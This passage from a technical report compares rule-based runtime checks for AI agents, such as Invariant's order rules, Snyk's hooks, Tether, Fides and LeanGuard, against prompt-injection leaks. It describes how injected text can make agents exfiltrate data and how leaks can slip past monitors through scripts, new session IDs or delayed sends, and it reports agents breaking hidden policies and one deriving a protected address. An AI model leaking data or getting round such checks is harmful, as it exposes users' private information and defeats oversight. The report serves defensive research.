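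It looks for the dangerous combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In the email assistant with a web search and two calendar tools, three of the five tools return text that outsiders can write, two return private data and three send something out. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, counting those in which one tool fills two roles, and an analysis of this kind could report them before the assistant first runs. Removing the web search leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Eliminating the rest would require removing every tool in one of the groups, which would make the assistant useless because it could no longer read email or could no longer send it.

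Order rules use the same idea of a source followed by a sink. A rule that forbids `send_email` after `get_inbox` describes one path through the graph. But a rule is checked against what the agent has done, so it can block an email to the attacker and still allow a reply to Peter. An analysis based on the list of installed tools gives the same warning in both cases, because the list is identical.

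Toxic flow analysis can take over the first step in writing a policy, where a developer lists the tools and identifies dangerous combinations. It is good at finding pairs that nobody thought of, such as a calendar invitation with planted instructions and a web search that carries data out. It cannot block an attack, so someone still has to remove a tool or add a rule before the method can "significantly reduce the attack surface", as Snyk Labs promotes it.

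Snyk Labs calls the method a hybrid that also uses data from running agents, while the preview in mcp-scan examined the servers and tools installed on the user's machine. The announcement includes no scoring formula or error rates. The November 2025 version of mcp-scan showed only the top three tools for a toxic flow unless the user asked for all of them, evidently because the volume of warnings was a concern.

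### Snyk's runtime products

In December 2025, Snyk returned to checking agents while they run. Huszcza (2025) announced Evo Agent Guard for the coding assistant Cursor in *From Code to Agents*, with access at first limited to selected partners. It reconstructs the agent's full trace and combines "deterministic rules with custom ML detectors", much as Guardrails did. By March 2026, Snyk's *Evo Agent Guard* also listed Claude Code as supported and included toxic flows among the built-in risk categories.

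The product entered open preview in June under the name agent behavior governance and became generally available in July. Snyk's *The New Security Control Point* (2026) explains how it works. Coding assistants offer hooks, which let another program step in before and after each tool call. Snyk's program uses them to compare the proposed action with everything that has happened in the session, and can log or block the action. The article gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and makes a network request in the same session, which is the kind of pattern the arrow in the Invariant language describes.

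Hooks improve on the old MCP proxy by also covering the assistant's built-in tools. But Snyk documents no way for existing users to load their Invariant rules. According to Snyk's *Policies & issues*, users build policies from drop-down menus, with up to 12 conditions on an asset's attributes. Such a policy can forbid a particular model or MCP server, but it can't express a rule such as "no outside email after reading the inbox".

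The runtime engine may well contain code or ideas from Guardrails, given who worked on it and how similar the descriptions are. But none of Snyk's product pages mentions the language, so it is safer for customers to assume existing rules will not carry over.

### What to choose in late 2026

| Situation | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| A few rules on tool names and arguments, already working | Keep version 0.3.5 and run it locally |
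| Many rules, or a bug that has to be fixed | Fork the checker |
| Developers across a company using coding assistants | Try Snyk's product |
| A new agent that needs only a handful of rules | Write the checks in the agent's own code or use a maintained policy engine |

Keeping the open-source checker is more reasonable than its age suggests, because a rule that compares tool names and arguments doesn't depend on an outside service. A pinned version should therefore keep giving the same results. The team should store a copy of the package and its dependencies, and rerun its test traces whenever it updates Python. Known faults, such as the broken upper limit of `count`, will remain, and the team may have to fix any newly discovered security flaws itself.

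Gateway is riskier to adopt. It has to keep up with changes to MCP and to several model providers' interfaces, but as of November 2025 it had not been updated since July. Rules that use `llm` are also at risk because they name OpenAI models from 2024 and will fail once OpenAI withdraws them.

A team can fork the code, which means developing its own copy separately. The Apache-2.0 licence allows this, including in commercial products, if the team keeps the licence and copyright notices and marks the files it has changed. The source archive is only 117 kilobytes, so one experienced developer could probably maintain the core. The detectors bring in large outside models and libraries, but the team can leave out those it doesn't need. A fork is hard to justify for a team that uses only three rules, and any team that starts one needs a second person who understands how the checker searches a trace.

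Snyk's product suits a security team that wants to oversee other people's coding assistants, but not a company that has built its own email assistant. Snyk's *Agent Behavior Governance* lists only Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot as supported agents. The same page gives a limit of 5,000 hook calls per machine per day. If each tool use takes one call before and one after, that allows 2,500 uses, which several agents working in parallel could exceed. The page does not specify whether further actions are blocked or go unchecked, so a buyer should ask Snyk. In one type of installation, Codex goes unmonitored if the developer declines a prompt.

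A buyer should also expect changes. Snyk documented new scan modes for its agent red-teaming feature in May 2026, then retired the feature in June. Customers also have to rewrite policies based on an older risk index, because those policies no longer raise issues.

Rules about a single call are easy to port. Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes a setup in which each MCP request is checked against policies and refused unless one permits it, which suits an allowlist. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* intercepts tool calls, accepts policies in Rego, and specifies what happens when the check itself fails, which Invariant Labs never documented for Gateway.

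Order rules take more work if the new engine sees only the current request. The agent's program then has to remember what happened earlier. For one rule this takes a few lines of Python:

```
class Session:
    def __init__(self):
        self.inbox_read = False

    def check(self, call):
        if call.name == "get_inbox":
            self.inbox_read = True
        if call.name == "send_email" and self.inbox_read:
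            if not is_internal(call.arguments["to"]):
                raise PermissionError("outside email after reading the inbox")
```

The program creates one `Session` per trace and calls `check` before every tool call. The function `is_internal` would contain the corrected address pattern. This version doesn't search through pairs of events, and any Python programmer can maintain it. But each new kind of source needs another variable, and with twenty order rules the code would be harder to review than the same policy in the Invariant language.

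For a new project with a few rules, the short Python version is the better choice because it avoids depending on a package that hardly anyone maintains. That would change if Snyk resumed work on the language. Signs of this would be a release after 0.3.5, replies to open issues, fixes for the faulty examples in the documentation, and a written commitment to keep the hosted service running.

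## What outside assessments say about its limits

Outsiders have written much more about the attacks Invariant Labs published than about its rule language. Researchers have tested rule-based checks for agents in general, mostly in 2026, but few mention Invariant. Nearly all the available measurements come from their papers, so anyone judging the language has to rely on results for similar systems.

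### Reactions to the language itself

Beurer-Kellner's Hacker News post presenting Guardrails got no comments and one point, the score every new post starts with. Five weeks later, the company's attack on GitHub's MCP server led to press coverage and a discussion on the same forum, but most of the argument was about whether GitHub, MCP or the user was at fault. OpenHands built the checker into its product, but the current version no longer includes it.

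Academic interest has been slight too. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) list the 2024 paper by Balunović and colleagues among work that uses formal rules or special-purpose languages to control data flow between tools. They separately cite the GitHub attack as an example of harm from combining tools. They don't test the language. Their main criticism of the field is that its methods need labels for private or untrusted data, which people have to assign by hand or by guessing. Invariant rules need no labels, but a rule writer who lists the tools that return private data is doing much the same work.

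Three of the same researchers took part in a larger study a few months later, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). It names ten systems that enforce fixed rules on agents but does not include Invariant's.

Low interest in the language means that few people have looked for its faults, which may help explain why the faulty address pattern is still on the package page.

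### The case for checking sequences outside the model

The most favourable assessment is *Contextual guardrails for agentic AI*, on the practitioner Pratik Dhanave's website. It starts from the Slack leak, in which two individually harmless steps combine to cause harm, and argues that security decisions belong outside the model, in software that a prompt injection cannot override. Dhanave's own system, Genie, does this with a chain of fixed policies that check every message before it reaches an agent. Dhanave recommends Guardrails as the fastest way for teams without such a system to get the same protection.

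This is an argument about design, since the article reports no test and gives only Invariant's announcement as its source. Its sample rule, which opens with `deny`, is not valid in the Invariant language either. A version with the same meaning would be:

```
raise "no links to Slack after reading a spreadsheet" if:
    (source: ToolCall) -> (post: ToolCall)
    source is tool:read_spreadsheet
    post is tool:slack_send
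    len(find("https?://", post.function.arguments.text)) > 0
```

Dhanave writes that such a rule fires every time, regardless of the model or the prompt. That is correct for this rule because it uses no classifier.

*Datalog for Agent Security Analysis*, a post by another practitioner, makes a related case without mentioning Invariant. In its example, five agents with three or four tools each can delegate work to each other, which creates well over a hundred paths from the user's input to sensitive data. Two short Datalog rules find all of these paths, and two more find the ones that pass through no security check. The analysis covers the system's design, so it also reports paths that no agent may ever take. The post acknowledges that the method finds only known dangerous patterns and cannot prove that nothing else will go wrong, a limit that Invariant policies share.

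Amazon has since adopted the idea, announcing rules for its agent platform in August 2026 that take earlier tool calls into account. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of the announcement, gives the same reason as Dhanave, that a call that is safe on its own may be harmful after the agent has read from an untrusted source. This is good evidence that the problem is real, but not that Invariant's solution is the best one.

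### Order is not data flow

The flow operator checks which event came first, and critics object that this does not show whether data moved from one to the other. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a coding agent that may read a confidential list of servers but may not upload it. The paper's system, also called Tether, labels each file and passes the label to any copy the agent makes. The table compares this system with an order rule that forbids every upload after a command involving the server list.

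| Step | Agent's command | Order rule | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` | Allows | Allows |
| 2 | Copy the server list over `report.txt` | Allows | Allows, and labels the report sensitive |
| 3 | Upload `report.txt` again | Blocks | Blocks |
| 4 | Copy a public template to `status.txt` | Allows | Allows |
| 5 | Upload `status.txt` | Blocks, a false alarm | Allows |

The order rule misses nothing here, and it would still block step 3 if the agent had first passed the list through several temporary files. However, it also blocks step 5 when it shouldn't. A rule writer could narrow the rule to files that received a copy of the list, but would then need a separate rule for each possible number of successive copies. Sistla and colleagues make this criticism of all monitors that keep only a history of events.

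Labels lose much of their advantage once the model reads the data. Tether then gives the agent's whole context the label of everything the agent has read, and any file the agent writes afterwards inherits that label. At that point, tracking is as coarse as it is with Invariant's arrow operator. An email assistant has to read most of the mail it works with, so it would gain less from labels than a coding agent that mostly moves files.

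*Sapien* (2026) describes a more modest improvement, a policy language that can store a value from one tool call and check it against a later one. Invariant rules can also compare two events, but Sapien's policies describe the sequences that an agent may carry out. For example, a rule might let an assistant reply only to people who have written to it. Written as a permission, the rule needs one earlier email whose sender matches the recipient. Written as an Invariant prohibition, it fires if any earlier email has a different sender, so after reading mail from two people the assistant can answer neither.

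An Invariant rule can block a forbidden email, but it cannot make an agent send a required one. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that must notify every attendee after it moves a meeting. In the same example, the agent moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and tells a colleague the reason. A rule against outside email would not prevent this leak, since the colleague works for the same company. Forbidding all email after the agent has read the calendar would prevent it, but would also stop the agent from notifying attendees.

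### Facts that are missing from the trace

A rule can only use information that the checker receives. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study cases in which that information doesn't include the deciding fact. In one case, a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The folder contains three files with innocuous names, but one lists pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. Nobody is attacking the agent, and nothing in the conversation or tool outputs shows that the file is restricted.

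Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, built a benchmark of 120 such cases, half of them risky and half harmless counterparts. They ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on every case and reviewed all 600 traces by hand. Each model broke the hidden policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases and made mistakes in two to eight of the 60 harmless ones.

A filter that looked only at content judged 68.8% of the 600 traces correctly, while Sentinel, the researchers' own checker, judged 93.0% correctly. Sentinel keeps a map of the organisation's people, documents and projects. Before an action runs, Sentinel applies it to a copy of the map and tests whether the result breaks any of seven conditions. One condition is that private data must not reach a person with lower clearance.

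The comparison favours Sentinel, as Wu and Gong acknowledge. They designed the benchmark and the checker together, and the map of 30 contacts and 40 documents contained the facts needed to decide the cases. A real company's records are larger and often out of date. The result shows how much the right facts help a checker, but not how often a company could supply them.

Invariant rules can use outside facts too, because a condition can call a Python function. This rule would cover the onboarding folder if the company wrote a function `may_receive` that looks up who may see a document:

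```
from company_directory import may_receive

raise "recipient may not see this document" if:
    (share: ToolCall)
    share is tool:share_files
    (path: str) in share.function.arguments.paths
    not may_receive(share.function.arguments.to, path)
```

The objection therefore applies more to the published rules than to the language. Most of those rules use only tool names, arguments and the text of outputs. The language doesn't help with the function or the records behind it, which are most of the work in the improved rule.

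Actions can be missing from the trace as well, for example when a Python script started by the agent opens a file or sends a network request. *ActPlane* moves the check into the operating system, where such effects are visible. In its test of 38 rules, it handled 86 of 114 violations correctly, while the systems it was compared with handled 27 to 44. Better visibility may explain only part of the gap, because a correct result also required translating the rule properly, giving the agent useful feedback and getting it to recover.

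### Attacks that turn on meaning

In *AgentTrust*, the independent researcher Chenglin Yang divides dangerous actions into those whose text shows the danger, such as a command to delete the whole disk, and those that look exactly like harmless actions. For example, an engineer fixing a fault and a thief may both run `kubectl get secret`, which displays stored credentials. Yang argues that no rule can tell such a pair apart, so writing more rules will not help.

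To test this, Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems to 170 existing rules, then ran the set with and without the pack on 189 actions that had not been used to write the rules. A second person, who was not an author, had independently checked the labels. The table gives the accuracy in six of the eight categories.

| Category | Original rules | With the added pack | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
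|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credentials | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Network traffic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build pipelines | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All eight categories | 48% | 56% | 85% |

The rules did badly on unfamiliar material. Even with the added pack, they missed a third of the dangerous actions and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. But Yang's claim that rules gain nothing where meaning matters is too strong. Yang places the last five categories of the table in that group, and two of them, network traffic and build pipelines, improved by 13 and 12 points. The categories also average only about 24 actions each, so a single action can change a result by about four points.

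Rules did much better on 630 actions of the kind they were designed for, reaching 95.4%, ahead of every model working alone. Adding a model that could only make a verdict stricter raised the figure to 98.3% and cut missed attacks from about 21 to 3, out of 344 dangerous actions. Combining rules with a model is therefore a better choice than using either alone, at least for familiar threats.

Yang neither tested nor cited the Invariant language. The rules in the test mostly match text in a single action, whereas an Invariant rule can also take earlier events into account. For example, it could forbid `kubectl get secret` only after the agent has read a public bug report. Such a rule checks whether an outsider could have influenced the agent, which is easier than judging intent. It would still block an honest engineer whose agent had read such a report, while allowing a thief to type the request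 directly.

Yang's test used a fixed set of actions, so it doesn't measure how well the judges would resist an attacker who keeps trying. The detectors are weakest against this kind of attacker.

### Who writes the rules

A team must decide exactly what an agent must not do before it can write a rule. Hong and colleagues found that even specialists often skip this step. In 49 of the 80 agent security and safety benchmarks they reviewed, the agent received no safety requirements, and in another 19 it received only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Seven contained requirements precise enough to check, but two of those applied them only to individual tasks. The other five all concerned agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. It is therefore easier to write a policy for an airline assistant than for an agent that can do anything on a computer.

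The amount of rule writing is manageable for a narrow agent. *LEANGUARD* covered 43 tools in three customer service settings with 45 rules, or 583 lines. An AI tool drafted the rules and people corrected them. Two of the finished rules were stricter than the written policy they came from, and on their own they stopped 164 calls. Someone who reads only the rules would not notice this kind of error.

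*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automates the translation, turning an agent's written instructions into policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, and the paper leaves rules about the order of actions to future work, so the method as it stands would give little help to a developer who needs such rules.

### What simple rules can achieve

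Hong and colleagues also provide the best evidence in favour of rules. They examined two benchmark policies, for an airline assistant and an in-car voice assistant, and a medical records policy that they had language models write. The three policies contained 126 requirements for the agent. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. The other 33 concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and what counts as an explicit request.

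They then ran the agents with and without these checks. All the agents had the full policy in their instructions.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

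With the checks on, violations fell to zero in every test, which was certain in advance because the same code defined violations and blocked them. Task completion is more informative. It rose in all four tests, although the two airline gains are small enough to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, since an agent that is told why a call failed can try a permitted one. This supports Invariant Labs' suggestion to return a rule's error to the agent.

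The study gives much stronger evidence for simple rules than for the arrow. Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only checking a call's arguments, restricting the format, asking the user or showing a fixed reply. The other five, all from the medical policy, needed rules about order or data flow. For many company agents, a few checks inside the tools would enforce most requirements, and a separate rule language would add little.

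But these policies were mostly about honest mistakes and customers asking for things they may not have. The Slack and GitHub attacks combine permitted calls, so checking each call alone would not stop them. Even in customer service, order can matter more than Hong and colleagues' count suggests. Of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped in its three settings, 411 came too early, usually before the agent had identified the customer or read the record. Part of the difference is in classification, because Hong and colleagues sometimes added the customer's identity to the call as an argument, which turned a question about earlier steps into a check on one call.

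Rules can also block useful work. On a second benchmark, LeanGuard reduced the success of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the agents permission to read but not to write, so every task that required a change failed. In customer service, where the policy fitted the job, the same system lowered the completion rate by only about two points.

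Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, found a similar pattern in 3,621 trials of a proxy that can block a call or remove protected fields from a result before the model reads it. In the main comparison, exposures of protected data and forbidden changes fell from 57.6% to 0.2% of trials. Completed requests also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because many of the baseline successes had broken the rules. In four trials an agent still produced a protected email address by working it out from the person's name and the company's usual format. An order rule or a detector on the inbox would also miss this, because the agent never read the address.

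### One task under other designs

The email assistant's main rule, which forbids emailing outsiders after reading private data, is a useful test of what newer designs add. Nobody has published results for all of them on this task, so those in the table were worked out by hand from how each system operates. In the first case, the assistant reads private mail and then sends a supplier an unrelated order. In the second, it leaks the mail through a Python script. In the third, it saves the mail to a file and sends it the next day in a new session.

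| Design | Unrelated order | Leak through a script | Leak the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant order rule | Blocks | Misses | Misses, unless the rule covers the file |
| Fides | Allows if the model never read the mail | Blocks if the script tool passes labels on | Blocks if the file keeps its label |
| Tether | Allows if the agent only copied the mail | Blocks | Blocks if it keeps labels between sessions |
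| LeanGuard | Allows once the user confirms | Blocks scripts whose effect it cannot model | Asks the user to confirm |
| Amazon's temporal policies | Allows after the time limit | Misses if the script bypasses Amazon's gateway | Misses if the session ID is new |

Microsoft's Fides labels each piece of data by how confidential it is and how far to trust it. It can also keep a tool's output in a variable that the model can pass on but not read. The assistant could then forward an invoice to the accounts department without the invoice entering its context, and could still email the supplier later. An order rule blocks both messages because it checks only whether the assistant has fetched private mail.

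However, Fides has to control how the agent plans its steps, whereas Invariant's checker can run in a proxy outside an existing agent. Fides also needs a label for every tool's output. Doshi and colleagues point out that MCP servers provide only a few optional hints, which the protocol advises clients not to trust. They propose making labels compulsory, but have so far tested this only in a mathematical model of a small system.

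Tether tracks what a command actually does by running it on a temporary copy of the file system, recording its requests to the operating system and holding back network traffic until everything passes the policy. It would detect an email that a script sends directly. Sistla and colleagues tested it on 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. It blocked every attack within its scope, with false alarms in 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes attacks through databases and background services, and attacks that break no data-flow rule. An assistant whose mailbox is on a remote server would often fall outside it. Tether also needs a sandbox for every command and an initial list of sensitive files.

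LeanGuard adds rules that rely on trustworthy evidence about the past. They can require that something happened earlier, or that a condition has held ever since, and can limit this to one customer or one order. For the email assistant, a policy could require the user's approval for each outside email. Each approval would cover only that exact email and work once, and a sentence in the inbox claiming that the user has agreed would not count. LeanGuard refuses the call if a fact is missing. Invariant Labs never documented what its checker does in that case. The researchers have also proved, in the proof language Lean, that the program which evaluates the rules follows their definition, but this doesn't show that the rules are the right ones. A team using LeanGuard would need someone who can read Lean, and software that fetches trustworthy facts from the mail system before every call.

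Amazon's temporal policies are the closest to Invariant's order rules. They use a language called Dogwood. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Dogwood conditions can check whether an event occurred within a time window or whether a state has lasted since some event. The language can also count events or add up their values, for instance to limit the total an agent may pay out. The name of one AWS example policy, `TransferToLookedUpAccount`, suggests a permission that depends on a matching earlier step, like the rule about replying only to people who have written.

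A time limit reduces false alarms but protects poorly against leaks. If the ban on outside email ends an hour after the assistant has read the inbox, the assistant can send the afternoon's order to the supplier. It can also leak the private mail still in its context if the planted text includes an instruction to wait. The history also covers only one session, and the developer's program has to create the session ID and send it with every request. A program that starts a new ID too often erases the history the rule depends on. Invariant rules have a similar limit, because a new trace doesn't include the earlier reading of the inbox.
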